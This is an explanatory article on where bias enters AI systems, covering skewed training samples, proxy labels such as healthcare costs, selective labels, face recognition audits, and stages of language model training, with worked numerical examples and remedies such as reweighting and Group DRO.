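# Sources of bias in AI systems: skewed data, design choices and biased human feedback

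## What bias means and where it can enter an AI system

An AI system is biased if it systematically treats groups of people differently, or favours certain answers, in a way people judge unwanted. The best-known case is COMPAS, a risk score that many American states use to help decide on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, the dispute that followed prompted much of the research on the subject. Other examples include face-analysis software that works worst on dark-skinned women, and language models (models trained to predict the next piece of text) that repeat stereotypes. To check a system for bias, researchers group people by a sensitive attribute such as sex, race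 or age and compare how the system treats each group.

### Three meanings of the word

In statistics, "bias" is a neutral term. The bias of an estimator, a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from data, is its average estimate minus the true value. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine that Amazon's estimates of delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. This is a statistical bias, and it can be measured without knowing anything about social groups. Statisticians sometimes choose a slightly biased estimator because its estimates can vary much less from one small sample to the next.

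People who build learning systems also use the term "inductive bias" for the assumptions a learner needs to go beyond its examples. Suppose a program has seen the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and must predict the number paired with 4. The answer 8 follows only if the program assumes the points lie on a straight line, since curves through the same three points can reach any value at 4.

The bias that concerns courts and job applicants is unwanted unequal treatment, and deciding what is unwanted requires a value judgement. A 2016 investigation looked at the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the service covered less than half as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas and colleagues note that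 a system favouring ZIP codes ending in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry. The racial gap is objectionable because of the history of segregation behind it.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias broadly as deviation from a standard, and a system can deviate from one standard while meeting another. In the figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers. That share deviates from women's share of the population, but whether it deviates from a moral standard depends on what explains it and on what the share ought to be. They add that developers of a system for allocating healthcare might deliberately train it on unrepresentative data so that it meets a moral standard by departing from present statistics.

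The hardest disagreements concern systems that reflect the world accurately. The average Black American has less wealth and income than the average white American, so a lender's model may score Black applicants lower on average without ever receiving their race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two opposing views of such cases. The philosopher Eva holds that fair scores must track each group's actual rate of the outcome, so it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. Hellman holds that if past injustice produced the difference, a bank that acts on it compounds that injustice. This gives the bank a moral reason to refrain, though other reasons can outweigh it. Both sides can accept the same data and still disagree about whether a score's fairness depends only on evidence or also on what the resulting decision does to people whom earlier wrongs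 left worse off. Measuring the system can't settle that question, so a claim that a system is biased is incomplete without a stated standard of fairness.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, adopt a distinction between allocative harm, where a system withholds a resource or opportunity such as a loan, and representational harm, where it stigmatises or stereotypes a group. Allocative harm gets more attention, partly because refusals are easy to count. Sweeney's study of online search, which the encyclopedia reports, found representational harm: searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to return a result about an arrest record.

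### Measuring a gap between groups

A group gap is the difference between two groups in some measured rate. Three rates recur in the literature. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The other two compare the decision with the actual outcome, and the textbook's chapter *Classification* defines them as conditional probabilities. The true positive rate is the probability that the system outputs "yes" when the right answer is yes, and the false positive rate is the probability that it outputs "yes" when the right answer is no. In the invented figures below, a bank's model approves or refuses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and "yes" means the model predicts that the applicant will repay.

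| | Group A | Group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 24 | |
| Would default | 40 | 60 | |
| Would default, but approved | 8 | 6 | |
| Selection rate | 56/100 = 56% | 30/100 = 30% | 26 points |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% | 10 points |

The model is right about 80 people in group A and 78 in group B, so its overall accuracy is almost the same for both. Yet a creditworthy applicant from group B is twice as likely to be refused as one from group A (40% against 20%). A flawless model would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so 20 points of the 26-point selection gap would remain. Eva and Hellman disagree about whether those 20 points count as bias. When groups repay at different rates, no model that separates good risks from bad can close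 all three gaps at once.

Auditing a real system is harder than working through an invented example. A bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Gaps between small groups are also uncertain. With 60 creditworthy applicants in one group and 40 in the other, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points. The meaning of an error also depends on what "yes" stands for. A false positive from the bank's model is a loan to someone who will default, while a false positive from COMPAS can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

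### The making of a classifier

In June 2020 an image-sharpening program turned a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and added that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recounts the public quarrel this started between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team. Suresh and Guttag object, without calling the remark false, that it treats data as a finished object, separate from the human choices that produced it, and that some problems arise outside the data. The final version of their paper, from 2021, lists seven sources of harm in the process leading from the world to a decision, adding learning bias to the six in the first version.

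Bias can affect the bank's model before anyone collects a record. *Historical bias* arises when the state of the world makes even perfectly sampled and measured data lead to a harmful model. The bank then picks a target population, perhaps everyone in one state who has applied for a loan, and draws a sample. *Representation bias* arises when the sample contains too few members of some group for the model to work well on that group. Next, the bank decides what to record. Nobody can observe creditworthiness, so the bank uses a stand-in such as a credit score. *Measurement bias* arises when a stand-in measures its target badly or measures it differently for different groups. A recorded quantity that replaces the outcome itself, such as arrests in place of crimes, is called a proxy label.

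The bank's engineers now split the data. Of 1,000 records, they might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Training adjusts the model to minimise an objective, typically some average of its errors. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. *Learning bias* comes from modelling choices, such as the objective, that widen differences in performance between groups. *Evaluation bias* arises if the test data do not resemble the people the model will serve, or if a single average hides poor results for one group. The engineers then choose a cut-off that turns a score between 0 and 1 into a yes or a no, and loan officers start to act on the result. *Deployment bias* arises when a system is used differently from how it was intended. For example, some courts have used scores meant to predict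 reoffending to help set sentence lengths.

Distinguishing the sources of bias matters because each needs its own fix, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with two hypothetical colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and its performance on women improves. Her co-worker trains a model to select laboratory technicians from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as labels, and it recommends far fewer women than men. He also adds many more examples of women, but the model's recommendations don't change.

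In their notation, *s* is the step that samples people from the population, *t* is the step that turns the true outcome into a recorded label, and *f* is the function the model learns from the result. Collecting more data changes only *s*. That can help the researcher, whose sample had too few women, but not her co-worker, whose problem was in *t* because the same assessors rated every new résumé. If those assessors mark down three in ten qualified women, increasing the number of such women in the data from 100 to 10,000 only makes the model's estimate of that penalty more precise. Fixing the problem requires changing the ratings or replacing them with a better measure of who does the job well.

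The scenario is a thought experiment, and remedies do not match sources of bias as neatly as it suggests. Suresh and Guttag say that deliberate over- or under-sampling may counter historical bias, and that a more balanced sample can also reduce learning bias. They give no checklist of remedies, to avoid implying that a complete one exists. Still, their scheme is more detailed than that of Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing, technical and emergent. Stinson tests the 1996 scheme on Street Bump, a Boston app that reported potholes from drivers' phones and so favoured wealthier districts, where more people owned smartphones. All three labels fit, because smartphone ownership was already unequal, the app depended on certain phones, and its designers misjudged its users. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, the problem is mainly sampling, and the remedy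 is to gather reports from the streets missing from the data.

### The making of a language model

A language model goes through more stages than the bank's classifier, and people supply the material at each one. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, mostly from the web. Bias can enter through who writes on the web, what they write, and which pages the developer filters out. In instruction training, the model imitates example replies to requests and picks up the habits of the people who wrote them. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters record which of two answers is better, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers from these preference labels, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A preference label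 is a proxy for the quality of an answer, so a rater's prejudice is a case of measurement bias. The final stage is use. Models are increasingly used as agents that carry out tasks in steps, and tool results and messages from other agents can then introduce a slant that was absent from the model's training.

Researchers can now watch some of this happen because a few developers publish copies of their models saved during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 such copies on paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. They counted how often a model assigned the stereotype a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within the first 7% or so of pretraining. Later stages changed the overall score little.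 The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the test measures the probability of set sentences rather than behaviour in conversation.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a different bias, a lean towards harmless options, in a related model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, from the end of pretraining through the later stages of training. The lean stayed about the same during instruction training, then jumped when the developers trained the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A sister model built for reasoning went through the same stages but did not acquire the lean. Its preference pairs ranked the quality of reasoning, whereas the first model's pairs ranked chat replies. This suggests that the content of the preference data caused the lean, although the comparison covers only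 two models. Many developers would welcome a lean towards harmless options, so calling it a bias in the objectionable sense requires a further judgement.

### Copied, enlarged or newly created

A system can copy the bias in the material it receives or amplify it. In the lending example, group A repays 60% of the time and group B 40%, a gap of 20 points. A model whose only information about applicants is their group would copy that gap if it approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B at random. But *Classification* shows that the rule that minimises errors is to answer yes whenever the chance of repayment exceeds one half. The same model, following this rule, would approve everybody in group A and nobody in group B. The gap would grow to 100 points because of the decision rule, even though the records are the same. This is called bias amplification, which means that the output bias is larger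 than the bias in what the system was given.

A system can also create a gap between groups when its input records no prejudice. Stinson reports that in 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks later than the others, and the overwhelming majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names contained no errors or unfair ratings. The harm came from applying a neutral rule when teachers were scarce, and the boards could have avoided it by drawing lots.

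Biases in language models are harder to trace to one stage, because each stage builds on the model the previous stage produced. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases, such as letting prior beliefs affect a judgement of whether an argument is valid. On one test of that kind, scored from −1 to 1, T5 scored −0.03 after pretraining and 0.50 after instruction training, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Both models thus showed a clear bias only after instruction training. The researchers then swapped the two instruction datasets and measured 32 biases in the retrained models. Models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared their instruction data, which suggests that instruction training had mostly brought out tendencies already present. Comparing scores before and after a stage can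 therefore show when a bias appeared, but finding its cause takes an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others fixed.

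## Training samples that leave groups out

Choosing the training sample is the earliest step that a developer controls. A model can serve a small group badly even when every record in the sample is correct, because most training minimises average error, which weights each record equally. A group with few records therefore has little influence on the resulting model.

Suppose group A makes up 95% of the data and group B 5%, and training must choose between two rules.

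| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on group A | 2% | 4% |
| Error on group B | 30% | 10% |
| Average error | 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4% | 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.3% |
| Errors among 10,000 people | 190 in A, 150 in B | 380 in A, 50 in B |

Training picks rule 1, although it is wrong about members of B fifteen times as often as about members of A. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the choice, because each rule's average error would stay the same. Training would pick rule 2 only if B made up more than one eleventh of the data, or about 9%.

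The conflict arises because neither rule suits both groups. If a more flexible model could reach an error rate of 2% on A and 10% on B, its average error would be 2.4%, and training would select it over both rules. How much accuracy a small group loses therefore depends on its share of the data and on whether one model can fit all groups.

### Skewed samples and small minorities

In one form of representation bias, the sample misrepresents the population, which statisticians call selection bias. Suresh and Guttag cite medical data that include only the patients whom doctors considered ill enough to screen. A sample can also go out of date, as when a developer uses thirty-year-old records from Boston to make predictions about the city today. The developer can fix such a sample by collecting data on the people it missed.

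Even a sample that matches the population perfectly can contain too few examples of a minority for a model to learn from. If group B is 5% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 people contains about 50 members of B, which is too few even to measure the model's performance on B precisely. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 500. If a larger sample is too expensive, the developer has to over-sample B, which makes the data less like the population.

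### ImageNet and Gender Shades

ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs first released in 2009, became a standard training set for image classifiers. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) identified the country of origin of as many images as they could from the 2011 release, which contained 14 million. About 45% of the images they identified came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. ImageNet's animal pictures have a similar slant. According to *Bugs in the Data* (2022), 62% of its pictures of a "jay" show the blue jay, a North American species.

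To test whether geography affected recognition, Shankar and colleagues asked raters in Hyderabad to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on a version of ImageNet with 1.2 million images was far less likely to recognise these men than the bridegrooms in the standard test set, and it tended to label them as chain mail. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on a different mix of countries, so they did not show directly that the American slant caused the errors. The raters also found the pictures through web search, which relies on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the hardest cases.

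*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face analysis, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were of little use for comparing groups. In one released by the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final classification of each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but their error rates differed widely between groups.

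| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of both lighter and darker skin. On those portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker women and no one else. Dark skin alone doesn't explain the gap well either, since Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of presenting gender, but the companies did not disclose that data.

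Microsoft's fix provided stronger evidence about the cause. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft balanced its datasets after the audit and quickly and dramatically improved performance on Black women.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition software, unlike software that guesses gender, scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match if the score passes a cut-off. It has become very accurate on good photographs. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the error rate for comparing two portraits fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. But the rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, still differs widely between groups. Among the ten best systems in the March 2025 data that the Federation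 analysed, the false positive rate averaged about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and was 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

These ratios are uncertain because some groups in the tests are small, and countries differ in their cameras and in how often they attach the wrong name to a photograph. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that differences between racial groups are closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed the relative gaps over successive versions, while SenseTime's widened. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the gaps have persisted in NIST's latest results.

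NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of the gap in false positives between groups. A system trained on few faces from a group may not learn the features that distinguish its members, so it wrongly matches photos of different people. Missed matches depend more on the photograph, for example when a camera under-exposes dark skin. Better lighting can reduce missed matches but will do little to reduce false positives if the system never learned to tell the faces apart.

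British police use facial recognition software to run about 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. When the person sought was not in the database, the software at one cut-off proposed somebody in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. Because the database was balanced, a surplus of Black or Asian faces in it can't explain the difference. A stricter cut-off removed all the false positives, but the software then found the right person in 91.9% of searches instead of nearly all. The laboratory did not examine the training data.

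Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were still running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec said it had significantly reduced bias since version 5.5. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that a replacement from Idemia has settings at which performance does not vary significantly between groups. Even so, police inspectors found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

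### Languages and writers in web text

Some languages have a much larger share of web pages than of the world's speakers. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a main source of pretraining text. In its 2025 crawls, English was the main language of a little over 40% of pages. Hindi, which some 600 million people speak, accounted for roughly 0.2%. Developers may increase this imbalance. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, it said that just over 5% of the pretraining data was in more than 30 languages other than English, and that it did not expect the model to do as well in those languages as in English.

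Developers then filter the pages to remove spam, obscenity and broken text, and the filters remove some groups' writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a dataset from which Google had dropped every page containing a word on a list of mostly sexual and obscene terms. This filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier identified as African American English, and 6.2% of those it identified as white-aligned English. Such classifiers are rough, but classification error alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

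Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia and books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for the language model GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. In separate tests, the scores did not correlate with whether a news source was factual or whether a book had won literary prizes. Such a filter can therefore reduce the share of text by poorer or rural writers without making the training data more accurate.

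Models generally perform worse in languages with less training data, but the gaps are smaller than the differences in data would suggest. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), by Xuan and colleagues, tested 36 models on the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3 points between well-supported and poorly supported languages. The best models do better in poorly supported languages. In OpenAI's 2025 tests on professionally translated exam questions, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored about 81% in Yoruba and 88% or more in 13 other languages, including Swahili. Yoruba makes up a tiny fraction of the web, so much of what the model knows must carry over from other languages. Exams translated from English may miss weaknesses in local knowledge or everyday conversation.

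### Collecting more data

Extra data from a neglected group helps most when the group differs from the others in ways the model has not yet learned. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error as the sum of three terms, *a*/*n*<sub>g</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *b*/*n*<sup>*q*</sup> + *c*, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of records from the group, *n* is the total from all groups, and the other letters are constants estimated for each group. If the first term is large, more records from that group will help. If the second is large, records from any group will help. If most of the error lies in *c*, perhaps because the dataset's photographs are too dark, more of the same data will not help. The formula fits the observed trends, but the estimates of its constants are sometimes very uncertain.

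*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) changed each group's share of a fixed amount of training data in image and language tasks. The effect on a group's accuracy varied widely across datasets, models and attributes, and the paper links this effect to how separate the groups are in the model's internal representation. With a fixed budget, adding a record for one group means leaving out a record for another, so a small trial is worth running before a large collection effort.

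Records can differ between groups even when each group has the same number of them. The face dataset BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of images of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the Asian and Indian faces are consistently larger in the frame. A category such as "Asian" can also hide an imbalance between, say, Korean and Vietnamese faces. In some experiments with balanced data, accuracy was still unequal, so other causes must contribute.

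### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

Reweighting makes each record from a small group count more than once in the average. In the example with two rules, training switches to rule 2 once each record from B counts more than 1.9 times. This requires no new data, but the switch adds 190 errors in A while preventing 100 in B. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much an error harms a member of each group.

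Heavy weights also magnify chance quirks in a small sample. To give 50 records from B the same total weight as 950 from A, each B record must count 19 times, so any mistake in its label also counts 19 times. The weighted average of all 1,000 records is then about as noisy as a plain average of 190. Reweighting also has little effect if the model already fits every training record and fails only on new ones.

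Developers of multilingual models reweight their training data by sampling rare languages more often. For XLM-R, a model of 100 languages, Facebook's researchers raised each language's share of the text to the power 0.3 and rescaled the results to sum to one. With only two languages, at 99% and 1%, this would raise the smaller one's share to about 20%. The model would then train on each page in that language about 20 times as often, which adds repetition but no new content, and it would train less on the larger language.

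A more direct method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest. It would choose rule 2, whose worst group has an error of 10%, over rule 1, whose worst group has 30%. A 2026 paper, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applies the method to language models, but groups problems by difficulty instead of people by their traits. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the method works poorly when one group's labels are much noisier than the others'. If 15% of a group's labels are wrong at random, even a perfect rule appears to be wrong 15% of the time, and training may keep prioritising that group or start memorising its wrong labels.

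Group DRO also requires group labels, which many datasets lack. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a substitute that minimises the average loss on the worst-served fraction of records. If that fraction is about the size of the smallest group, this average is an upper limit on the worst-off group's loss, but it can be far above the actual loss. In the example, if the fraction is 5% and each error counts as 1, the limit is 3.4/5 = 68% for rule 1 and 4.3/5 = 86% for rule 2. The method therefore picks rule 1 again, because it treats errors concentrated in B the same as errors scattered across A. Real training usually measures how wrong each prediction is, which can change the choice.

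*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) compares the case for protecting the worst-off group to John Rawls's argument against utilitarianism, and acknowledges that the same objections apply, including that the approach is extremely averse to risk. The paper also warns that corrupted records can be mistaken for a neglected minority, because the model does badly on both. Before training on the records where the model does worst, a developer therefore needs to inspect a sample to see whether they come from a group the model has failed to learn or are mislabelled.

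## Labels that measure the wrong thing

Even a balanced sample can produce a biased model if the labels measure the wrong thing. Designers who want to predict a quantity *Y*, such as how much medical care a person needs, often train the model on a proxy label *Z*, such as how much the person's care cost. The model can still rank people correctly if *Z* falls short of *Y* by the same proportion for everyone, but not if the shortfall differs between groups.

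Suppose a patient's spending equals medical need multiplied by access to care, and access is 1.0 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Each group has ten patients, with needs from 1 to 10. A hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted spending is at least 7, and its model predicts spending perfectly.

| Medical need | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in group A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
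| Spending in group B | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

The hospital helps A patients with a need of 7 or more, but B patients only if their need is 10. Among patients with a need of at least 7, it helps all four in group A but only one of the four in group B. The model reproduces the 30% shortfall in its labels, and the cut-off turns that into a 75-percentage-point gap in the true positive rate. Testing the model against recorded spending shows no errors in either group, and adding more records of the same kind would not change that. The hospital can see the gap only if it measures need separately for at least some patients.

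### A health-risk score that predicted costs

The best-documented case is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the score's inputs, its outputs and the label it was trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

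At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. But the score predicted its label, total medical costs in the following year, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 that year and white patients $4,995.

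The two comparisons differ because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare keep some patients from getting care, and that distrust and doctors' behaviour also play a part.

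They then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This overstates what a hospital could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that a hospital would have to predict. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models on the same inputs, which excluded race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

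| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share and made the model worse at finding expensive patients. Even this label may understate illness among people with poor access to care, since a diagnosis usually requires a visit to a doctor.

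The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### After the study

In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the score, to show that the score did not discriminate or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", as intended. The study had found the same thing. But the regulators' complaint was that the score underestimated need, which it could do even while predicting cost accurately.

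A 2024 federal rule requires hospitals and insurers to assess whether algorithms used in patient care rely on information about race, sex, age or disability, Fierce Healthcare reported. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed that it still enforces the rule's protections against racial discrimination, after a court struck down the parts on gender identity. The cost model would have passed a check of inputs alone, because it never received patients' race.

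Newer models can have the same weakness. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays. Its developers compared predicted visits with actual visits for each racial group, but visits depend on access to care as well as on health.

Better cost prediction can even widen a gap. Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, adjusts its payments to private plans according to their members' predicted costs. In 2026, *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* presented a more accurate model than the existing formula. The model placed 15.8% of Black members in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, close to the 16.0% whose actual costs were in the lowest tenth. The existing formula placed 10.1% there. If some of those members spend little because they struggle to get care, a more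 accurate model would direct less money to the plans of people who already receive too little care.

### Choosing between labels

Designers usually work with the data they have instead of first defining what they want to measure and then collecting data to fit. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in healthcare and education, who mostly worked this way. They weighed a label's validity against how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would work elsewhere and how much it would cost. If a label proved hard to predict, they might replace it with another. These habits favour labels like medical spending, which insurers already record in detail.

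The choice of label can reverse a gap between groups, as research on American tax audits shows. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They then simulated audits of 1.45% of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, with two models that used the same tax returns but different labels.

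| Basis for choosing audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The gap reverses because the two labels measure different errors. The people who underreported most tended to hide business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a claimant could list lead to overclaimed credits, and these mistakes appeared more common on Black claimants' returns. The IRS keeps its method confidential, but the close match between the first two rows suggests that it was looking for overclaimed credits.

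Audits chosen by total underreporting would also uncover more per return, about $10,200 instead of $6,000, though each audit would cost more. The IRS could still have reasons to prioritise credits, in which case the label measures what the agency wants and the dispute is about policy.

Developers can compare labels for bias before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) did so for the three labels in the health-risk study, using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. The method identified the least biased of the three, but it can only choose among labels already recorded.

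### Past decisions as labels

When no record of success exists, designers often train a model to imitate people's past judgements. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built models that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

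Amazon's hiring models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral towards the terms it had found, but it could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

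Most accounts attribute the penalty to biased past hiring decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that fair labels could have produced the same penalty. If the résumé data left out a qualification that mattered for the job and was more common among men, a model could use gendered words as a proxy for it. The remedy would then be to record that qualification, because editing the labels would not help. Amazon has not disclosed enough to show which explanation is right.

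### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Some labels, such as whether someone repaid a loan, exist only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. Similarly, a court can't observe whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have missed a hearing. Researchers call these selective labels, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in medical testing, hiring and child welfare.

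Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical on paper. After meeting them, a loan officer approves the 50 who seem most reliable, and 45 of these repay. Of the 50 she refuses, 25 would have repaid. The true repayment rate is 70%, but a model trained on the bank's records predicts 90%, because the records leave out whatever she noticed in the meetings. If the bank then lends to everyone with the same paperwork, three times as many people will default as the model predicts. Testing the model on past borrowers wouldn't reveal the problem, because the officer selected them too.

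The effect on a group depends on how the earlier decision-makers treated it. If they approved only exceptional applicants from group B, the model may overestimate how often other applicants from B will repay. If they approved almost no one from B, the model has few repayment records from that group to learn from.

A standard correction gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. This fails if the bank refused every applicant of a certain kind, because it then has no approved applicants of that kind to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. But experts can agree because they share a prejudice, and the method would then turn that prejudice into a label.

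*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers instead. A lenient loan officer may approve applicants whom a strict one would refuse, so the lenient officer's records provide some of the missing outcomes. This works best when applicants are assigned to officers at random.

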